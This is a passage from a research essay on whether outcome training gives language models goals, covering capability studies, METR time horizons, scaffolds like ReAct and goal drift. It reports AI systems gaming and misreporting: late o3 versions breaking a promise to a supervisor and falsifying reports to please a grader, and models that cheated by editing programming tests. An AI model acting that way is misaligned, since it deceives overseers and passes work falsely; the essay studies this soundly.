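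A model that makes hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the models' working on the hardest problems. On a set of school maths questions, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions it got right, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is unlikely to explain them because a guessed program rarely passes every test.

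In this comparison, training by prediction widened the range of problems a model could solve, whereas outcome training narrowed it. A model that learned to predict the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they had. But DeepSeek-R1's own skill came in large part from outcome training.

Yue and colleagues' definition of ability suits maths, where a program can pick out the one correct solution among 128. It fits many other goals poorly because they allow only one attempt, as when Nora has to reach the station on a particular morning. If her plan has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan works 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it works 90% of the time. A system can go from usually missing a goal to usually reaching it by becoming more reliable at steps it could already carry out.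 So it may be true both that outcome training adds nothing new and that it makes agents possible.

Some of the improvement also comes from better conduct. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, tracks an agent during outcome training for office work. The agent's score after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while its score on the tasks themselves rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the 21.3-point gain therefore came from avoiding penalised behaviour, such as calling tools that don't exist.

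### Getting the same results from a base model

If outcome training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, other methods should be able to produce some of the same gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changes only how the software chooses a base model's answers. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results, so answers that were already likely become much more likely.

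This differs from making each word choice more predictable. Suppose a model starts 60% of its plans for Nora with the bus, spread over six bus plans with a probability of 10% each. The other 40% all follow one bicycle plan. If the software squares the probabilities of the first word, the bicycle's share falls to

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.31.

If it squares the probabilities of complete plans, the bicycle's share rises to

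0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.73.

The second method takes account of where the first word leads. A real problem has too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du's software repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On a set of 500 maths problems, this raised a base model's accuracy from about 50% to about 75%, compared with about 79% after outcome training. On programming problems, it did slightly better than a model trained on outcomes only in maths. Each answer takes several times as much computation, and the method can only help where the model's most likely answers tend to be right. On questions about common misconceptions, it would presumably make the model give the mistaken answer more often.

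Venhoff and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They found patterns of activity in base models that correspond to kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. They then used a reasoning model to decide when the base model needed each kind, and strengthened the matching pattern at those moments. At best, this closed 91% of the gap between the two models on maths problems, although they intervened on only 12% of the tokens.

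But the base model relied on the trained model for timing, which matters a great deal in pursuing a goal. A system that can look for another route but doesn't do so when a tyre goes flat fails the obstacle test.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found similar evidence in the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. In all but one of the runs it examined, the models had already picked up this habit from earlier training on text, and outcome training multiplied it. More frequent use of "wait" doesn't necessarily mean better checking. Outcome training of this kind gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, so a word that does nothing can become more common because it appears in correct answers.

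### When training goes beyond the base model

The training method suggests why these limits appear and how a developer might get past them. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 0.8% chance.

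*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this as an equation in which the average reward R rises at the rate

dR/dt = κησ,

where κη is a constant for the training method and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards among attempts at the same problem. If rewards are 0 or 1, σ is √(R(1 − R)). It is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.03 when one in a thousand does, and 0 when none do. According to the report, reward stops rising at roughly the level that the starting model could reach with many attempts.

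That ceiling applies to a fixed set of problems, and developers can change the problems. They might start with easier ones, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn, then move to harder ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in this order can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Longer training may also help. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. It then solved some kinds of problem that its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model made.

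Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so a model could not have read about them. They first taught a model each function separately, then trained it on outcomes using problems that combined two functions. The model learned to combine functions in ways it had not practised, including combinations of more than two. Training it to predict correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

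This is probably the best evidence that outcome training can teach something new, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen. The new ability was still a way of combining skills the model already had, but pursuing a goal in an unfamiliar situation often requires combining skills. For example, a traveller who can cycle and read a timetable has to combine the two to catch a train from the next village.

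Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the training methods of early 2025. They suggested that larger training runs, better exploration, or many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Their experiments involved little such interaction. The models wrote one long answer to each problem and then received a score, so they didn't have to gather information from an environment along the way.

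### Knowing the right move and making it

Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models on tasks in which a model does need to find things out. The tasks included games with several buttons that give different rewards, much like those Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. The models settled too early on whichever button had given the best rewards so far and left some of the others untried. The smallest model also tended to press the button that appeared most often in the record, whether or not it gave good rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this but still settled too early.

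The researchers then asked whether the model didn't know what to do or knew but did something else. They told it to work out a standard rule in words before choosing. The rule gives each button the score

average payout + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how many of them were on this button. Suppose button A has paid 0.6 on average over 30 presses, and button B has paid 0.5 over 2. Their scores are about 1.08 and 2.36, so the player should press B, because two presses reveal very little about it.

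The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, the model often failed to follow it, taking the best action only 21% of the time and the greedy one 58%.

Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of capacities. The model has one of these, working out the best action, but largely lacks another, acting on the result. This also complicates the imitation view, because a model that imitates someone following the rule should predict that this person will press the button the rule selects, unless many of the people in its training text failed to act on their own reasoning.

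Training on outcomes narrowed the gap. Schmied and colleagues had the models reason in words, act and receive rewards for the results. When an action earned a reward, training made both the action and the reasoning that came before it more likely. The models then tried more of the buttons and lost less reward through bad choices. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75.

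Even after training, the models explored less than they should have. They explored more when the researchers added a small reward for pressing a button for the first time. Part of the improvement in exploration therefore came from rewarding it directly, and a model trained this way might try new buttons even in a game where it has already identified the best one.

### Whether the model learns to seek the reward

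Even if outcome training has made a model better at reaching goals, the model may still have no goal except the one in its prompt. But aiming for a high score helps in almost every training task, so a model might learn to work out what the grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward, and do that. This is hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves the same way as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

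Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the grader and the users disagree about a style called list comprehensions, for example, the measure is

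rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the users want them.

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers also tested cases where the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

Each part of this design rules out another explanation. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model obeying them, so the model has no obedient behaviour to copy. The researchers made the preferences conflict because, in earlier trials that gave only one party's preference, the models inferred that the other parties would want the same thing. They kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. When they did put the preferences in a prompt for GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and took the users' side.

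They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between users and leadership, or between either and the law. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

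The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the work without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
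|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one example, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the tests would probably decide its score, then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was clear, but each rate comes from about 300 attempts. A second task, in which the model could falsify official reports, gave a similar result.

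Without these documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did with the ones in which the grader rewards finishing, which suggests it already acted as if finishing was what counted. The documents lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking whichever way round they put the preferences, perhaps because they all draw attention to honesty, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone.

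Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests by editing them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded the models whenever their code passed. On coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's original open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that cheated. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

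### A goal in the weights

These results come close to meeting Kenton and colleagues' criterion for an agent. When the late version of o3 believes its actions have different effects, it changes what it does in a way that still gets a good score. The prompt doesn't mention this goal, and in the promise task the model pursues it against instructions it remembers. Nobody found anything like this in davinci, whose opinions depended on whether the prompt introduced Sarah or Bob.

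Højmark and colleagues are careful about how much this shows. They define reward-seeking by behaviour and treat it as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, here mostly short programming tasks. A model might think about graders when writing code but never in conversation. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants to protect some other goal by scoring well. They studied only one training run, and their method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it put the grader slightly ahead of users in three of four tests.

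Someone who holds the imitation view could say that outcome training has produced a new character, a programmer who tries to get high scores. That may be a fair description of how the network produces this behavior. But the character appears even when the prompt doesn't call for it, and its aim came from the scoring, since ordinary programmers in the training text aren't writing for a grader.

### How reward-seeking could spread

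Rewarding one thing can strengthen another that happens to come with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a trait's average changes by

covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's plans for Nora work, 20% of its plans are boastful, and half of the plans that work are boastful. Plans that are boastful and work then make up 5% of the total, so the covariance is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03. If training keeps only the plans that work, the share of boastful plans rises by 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3, from 20% to 50%, even though plans are rewarded only for working. In real models trained with GRPO, estimates from the equation closely matched how traits changed.

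*Beam Model Technical Report* predicts how common a behaviour will become from its frequency after the imitation stage and its advantage in reward. Outcome training adds to the logarithm of the behaviour's odds in proportion to that advantage. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, so the logarithm of its odds is −4.6. If each batch of training adds 0.05, the logarithm reaches 0, which corresponds to 50% of attempts, after about 92 batches. A behaviour that starts at 20% and has no advantage stays at 20%. Finding almost no reward-seeking before outcome training could therefore give false reassurance about what comes later.

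Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures. It divides the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it, so researchers can find out which pressure is making an unwanted trait more common.

Variety in the training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which reasons from a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see how this could happen, suppose a model trains on 200 batches, and each batch multiplies the weight of any strategy that works in it by 1.05. In each environment, the model can either use a trick that works only there or reason about what the grader will reward. That reasoning works everywhere but starts out 10,000 times rarer than the trick.

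| Environments | Batches in each | Growth of each trick | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking relative to a trick at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | × 17,300 | × 17,300 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | × 131 | × 17,300 | 1 to 76 |
| 20 | 10 | × 1.6 | × 17,300 | about equal |

In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. Developers usually add variety to stop models from relying on tricks that work in only one setting, but this could also encourage a model to think about its grader. The rise in reward-seeking in o3 is compatible with this explanation but does not test it, because Højmark and colleagues had no run with less variety to compare it with.

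## What tools and a loop added, and whether the goal holds

Some researchers changed how they trained language models, while others kept the weights fixed and changed the programs around them. If a predictor can become part of an agent this way, the same model should achieve more with a better program, which is roughly what early experiments with GPT-3 tested.

### Household plans

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 an example of a household task with its steps, then the name of a new task, and GPT-3 wrote the steps for it. Human readers judged 78% of these plans correct, compared with 70% of plans that people had written. But VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character carries out commands, could execute only 8% of GPT-3's plans.

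The simulator accepts a fixed set of commands, and some of them depend on earlier ones. A person can follow a plan that says "get the milk out", but the simulator needs separate, correctly worded commands for the character to walk to the kitchen, find the fridge, open it and grab the milk.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a second, much smaller network that measures how close two phrases are in meaning. GPT-3 proposes several versions of the next step, and the program finds the allowed command closest to each. It then picks the version with the highest value of

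similarity to an allowed command + β × average log probability of the step's words,

where β sets how much GPT-3's own preference counts. Suppose β is 0.3. "Fetch the milk", with a similarity of 0.9 and an average log probability of −1.2, scores 0.54. "Sort out the drinks" is likelier as text, at −0.8, but its similarity is only 0.5, so it scores 0.26. The program writes the command that matches the winner, "grab milk", into the prompt, and GPT-3 continues from there.

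With this step, and with examples chosen to resemble each new task, the simulator could execute 73% of the plans. People judged 66% of them correct, somewhat fewer than before, because the nearest allowed command does not always match what the plan described. The model was probably the original davinci, since the paper appeared in January 2022, shortly before OpenAI made its instruction-tuned models the default. If so, training on prediction was enough for GPT-3 to write sensible steps towards a stated target, and ordinary software made most of them usable.

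However, GPT-3 wrote each whole plan without learning what happened in the simulated home. If the fridge had been locked, the remaining steps would have been the same. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether GPT-3 finds another way when a step fails.

### Thought, action and observation

ReAct, a method from later in 2022, returns the result of each action to the model before it chooses the next one. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A, such as searching an encyclopedia. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, enlarge this set to

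A ∪ L,

where L is everything one can write in words. They call a piece of text from L a thought. A thought has no effect outside the model, but it becomes part of the text the model reads next, so it can change what the model does. A few examples in the prompt, with thoughts written by people, show the model the format.

Here is an invented example of a trace for the question "Is the author of *Frankenstein* buried in the city where she was born?"

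| Step | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | I need to find where the author of *Frankenstein* is buried. | Model |
| Action | search[grave of the author of Frankenstein] | Model |
| Observation | No page with that title. Similar pages: Frankenstein, Mary Shelley. | Program |
| Thought | Mary Shelley wrote it, so I should read her page. | Model |
| Action | search[Mary Shelley] | Model |
| Observation | Mary Shelley was an English novelist, born in London in 1797. | Program |
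| Action | lookup[buried] | Model |
| Observation | She was buried in Bournemouth. | Program |
| Thought | London and Bournemouth are different places. | Model |
| Action | finish[no] | Model |

When the first search fails, the model tries another. The observations come from outside the model, so they also limit the error Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. A model answering from memory might write "London" as the burial place and then base its next steps on that guess.

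Yao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, but also tested the text-davinci-002 version of GPT-3. On questions that require facts from more than one page, GPT-3 answered 30.8% correctly, compared with 29.4% for PaLM. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, GPT-3 completed 78.4% of 134 tasks, compared with 70.9% for PaLM. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain GPT-3's lead.

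The result in the game bears on goals because the object a player needs is often missing from the first place they look, so they have to look elsewhere. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, so the model had not learned to search houses by trial and error. The result counts against the view that such a system can't fit its actions to a target, and people who consider the whole loop to be the agent would expect it.

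The examples in the prompt may explain much of ReAct's success, though. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could disrupt the model's performance. If an example shows someone finding a fork, washing it and putting it in a drawer, a model can finish many similar tasks by copying the procedure and changing the nouns. That would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that the model could cope if washing stopped working.

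In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that let users type in goals for GPT-4 to pursue in a similar loop, using web searches and files. It resembled the tool that a commenter on the paperclip story had predicted. AutoGPT attracted a great deal of interest but often repeated itself and failed to finish.

### A base model in a modern scaffold

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help, later put a base model from the GPT-3 family into a more modern agent scaffold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which reports the work, used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single-step tasks that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research projects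 that take about eight hours.

On the longer tasks, the model writes one command at a time in a loop like ReAct's until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. On the one-step tasks, it gets a simple prompt with worked examples.

| Model | One-step tasks | Tasks of a minute to 30 hours | Eight-hour projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% | 0% |
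| GPT-4, first version | 98% | 23% | 0% |

Kwa and colleagues used davinci-002 as a stand-in for the original davinci because OpenAI advertised it as equivalent in performance. Some of the one-step tasks offer four choices, so a model can get a quarter of those right by guessing. If every task did, a model scoring 65% would know the answer to about 53% of them, because 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.47 ≈ 0.65.

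One transcript shows a reason for the zeros. The scaffold included a reminder to put the tool's name in special brackets before and after each command. Davinci-002 instead wrote lines that began with "bash >" or "python >", as in a recording of a terminal session. They contained commands to create a file called test.txt, wait ten seconds and close Python. The last line submitted a command to run main.py, a program the model had not written.

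This is a sensible continuation of a document about computers. The commands were recognisable as commands, but the scaffold could not use them in that form. A model that fails here never receives a result, so its score is weak evidence about whether it could have adapted to one. A model could probably be taught the format, as WebGPT was taught its browser commands. A program like the one Huang and colleagues built, which replaces each step with the nearest allowed command, might also have helped.

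gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct gives a better idea of what remains difficult when a model can follow instructions. It completed almost all of the one-step tasks and almost none of the others. Errors that build up over many steps can't easily explain so large a drop. If a longer task consisted of 20 such steps, a model that gets 95% of them right would finish

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the tasks, far more than 1%. The steps inside a real task are probably harder than the separate ones, and somebody has to choose them. The model also has to notice when one has gone wrong.

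The table doesn't isolate what each kind of training added, because the models differ in too many ways. OpenAI has not published the size of any of the three, and GPT-4 had newer training data, much more computing power and reinforcement learning on human ratings. Its 23% could come from better text prediction, better tuning or both. Later models such as o1 added outcome training, again along with other changes. To separate these causes, an experimenter would need to save one base model after each stage of training and run every version in the same scaffold, with enough help that the base version can write valid commands.

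The scaffold also suited some models better than others. Kwa and colleagues spent most of their effort getting good results from o1 and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they say such effort can make a very large difference.

### Trying something else after a failure

Kwa and colleagues also read a random sample of failed attempts by a later version of GPT-4, from November 2023, and by o1, which OpenAI had trained on outcomes.

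| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 attempts) | o1 (32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted too early | 8 | 16 |
| Made a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Chose a poor plan or tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating a failed action, as William James's iron filings do when they press against the card, accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failures in the sample and 6% of o1's. Two attempts to correct a short Python program show the difference between getting stuck and adapting. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, tried many times to fix the error, then gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted code in the wrong place and, after several failed edits, rewrote the whole file.

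The change from GPT-4 to o1 fits the idea that outcome training teaches a model to try a different approach after an error, because an attempt that repeats the error earns no reward. But the two models ran in different programs. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, while o1's scaffold collected six possible commands, had the model score each one twice, and ran the command with the highest average. This design resembles Gao's and gives a system several chances to avoid a command that has just failed. Kwa and colleagues had changed the program because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so outcome training had apparently not made it a good agent in the simpler loop.

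The samples also contain only failures. Since o1 solved more tasks, the ones it failed were harder, which may be why it gave up on so many. The table supports the claim that the o1 system repeated itself less, but it can't show how much of the reduction came from the model.

Even the newer models often acted before finding out what they needed to know. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file explaining how to use some software. Agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. In another task, they tried one text encoding after another when a single standard command would have identified the right one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar reluctance to explore in their button games.

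### How long a task a model can finish

METR condenses each model's results into a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it with the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the person's time, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.86. The model then completes about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

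On this measure, GPT-2 reached 2 seconds and davinci-002 about 9 seconds. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By May, the top figure was 16 hours, for Claude Mythos, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

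These figures describe a task's difficulty, and an agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only given the earlier attempts. Long horizons are therefore relevant to goals in Soares's behavioural sense, although they also depend heavily on skill.

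The estimates at both ends of the scale are uncertain. Guessing on multiple-choice questions affects those for GPT-2 and GPT-3. At the high end, METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks, and its range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It did not test the pre-2023 models on the new set.

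Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The overall trend seems more secure than the individual figures. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

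The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or a changing environment, and each additional kind lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Their tasks averaged 3.2 on this scale, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks inside the company rose between March and October 2026. It went from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

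Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such data with METR's benchmark at a stricter standard of 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours on the benchmark, while agents at OpenAI and Google managed about 16 and 9 minutes on real work. Part of the gap may come from whose time sets a task's length. When METR compared people on a few of its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 4 hours could therefore take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. That range would include the OpenAI figure but not the Google one. Newer models should also have longer benchmark horizons than Mythos Preview, which widens the gap again.

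In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models tasks that involve gathering information, thinking carefully and carrying out a plan. Some tasks use blocks whose heights a model can measure only roughly. The researchers measured each model's skills separately, predicted how well it would do on the tasks if it used those skills fully, and compared the prediction with its actual performance.

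Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 80 centimetres. The model's measured skills at comparing heights and stacking blocks predict a height of 100, but its towers average 92. It has then achieved

(92 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 60%

of the improvement it was capable of. A weaker model whose skills predict only 90 centimetres, and whose towers average 90, would be less capable but more goal-directed.

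Most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not make full use of their capabilities. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from how well it performed on them. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged effort had only a moderate effect.

The moderate effect is a small problem for the imitation view. If an assistant is a character, a prompt describing someone determined to succeed should produce more determined behaviour than one describing someone who has lost interest. A consistent level of effort looks more like a property of the model. But later training could have given the character a fixed temperament, as Marks and colleagues would expect. Someone who thinks prediction gives a system no goals could cite the ability the models left unused, but would also have to explain why the models used as much of it as they did.

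### Keeping to a goal under pressure

A goal in a prompt can also lose influence as the task goes on, and the three main views suggest different reasons. If the model only continues text, the goal is one sentence among thousands, and its influence should depend on how much the rest of the text supports it. On the imitation view, the goal belongs to a character, and a long record of the character doing something else is evidence that the character has a different goal. If the agent is the whole system, whether the goal lasts should depend on the program, for example on whether it repeats the goal or keeps good notes.

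A small calculation shows how drift could build up in a predictor. Suppose an agent has spent some time on a temporary goal and should now return to its main one. The model gives a 95% probability to a character who returns and 5% to one who carries on as before. Each action that serves the old goal is three times as likely from the second character. After three such slips, the odds of the second character have grown from 0.05/0.95 to

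(0.05 / 0.95) × 3³ ≈ 1.42,

which is a probability of 59%. Three accidents have made the wrong goal the more likely one.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a simulated stock-trading job and stated a goal in the prompt. In the pressure condition, messages in the environment pushed the agent towards a competing objective. In the switching condition, the agent first followed instructions to work on a different goal, then had to pursue its main one. Switching is a demanding test for a text predictor because the text already contains a long record of behaviour that no longer fits the current goal.

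Every model drifted from its goal to some degree. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, about 49 times what fits in the original GPT-3's context window.

Drift correlated with a growing tendency to follow patterns in the text as the text got longer. Both the text-only view and the imitation view predicted this, and the study gives little reason to choose between them. The strong result for Claude fits the view that the whole system is the agent, but the other agents in the study used different models, so we can't attribute the result to the scaffold alone. It is hard to describe a system that stays on its goal through 100,000 tokens of distraction as merely repeating the most recent text.

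Drift means losing a goal that the instructions set, whereas the late version of o3 kept pursuing one that no instruction mentioned.

### A map and a plan inside the network

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model has lost its goal or misunderstood its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) therefore combines a test of behaviour with an analysis of the network's internals. A language model had to move through a grid to a goal square, and the researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones.

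The model did worse on harder grids, as expected, but about as well when the researchers transformed a grid without changing its difficulty. A model that had learned only that goals tend to lie to the right, for example, would have failed on a mirror image of the same grid. These results are good evidence that the model adapts, at least within one simple kind of world.

The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. From this they could recover a rough map showing where the model and the goal were, as well as some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. If the goal is two squares to the right but the model's map puts it straight ahead, moving forward is a mistake on the actual grid but a reasonable step towards the goal's position on the map. An observer who saw only the move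 might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped pursuing the goal.

When the model reasoned in words before moving, its internal activity afterward contained less information about the general layout and more about what to do next. Sen Sharma and colleagues had found something similar in a model writing programs.

Of the three, the imitation view most directly predicted an internal map, since a model needs to represent a traveller's position and destination to predict the traveller's next step. Sutton's argument is about how a system learned, so a map does not conflict with it. The plans matter more to Butlin, for whom choosing by evaluating possible future states would count. But a probe can show that the moves are represented in the network without showing that the network compared them with alternatives. The model was also trained on more than text prediction, so the plans may not have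 come from prediction alone.

A more decisive experiment would change the goal's position in the model's internal map without changing the prompt. If the model then moved to the new position, getting around any walls in the way, the encoded goal would be guiding its choices. Running the same experiment on the base model would show whether outcome training was necessary for this.
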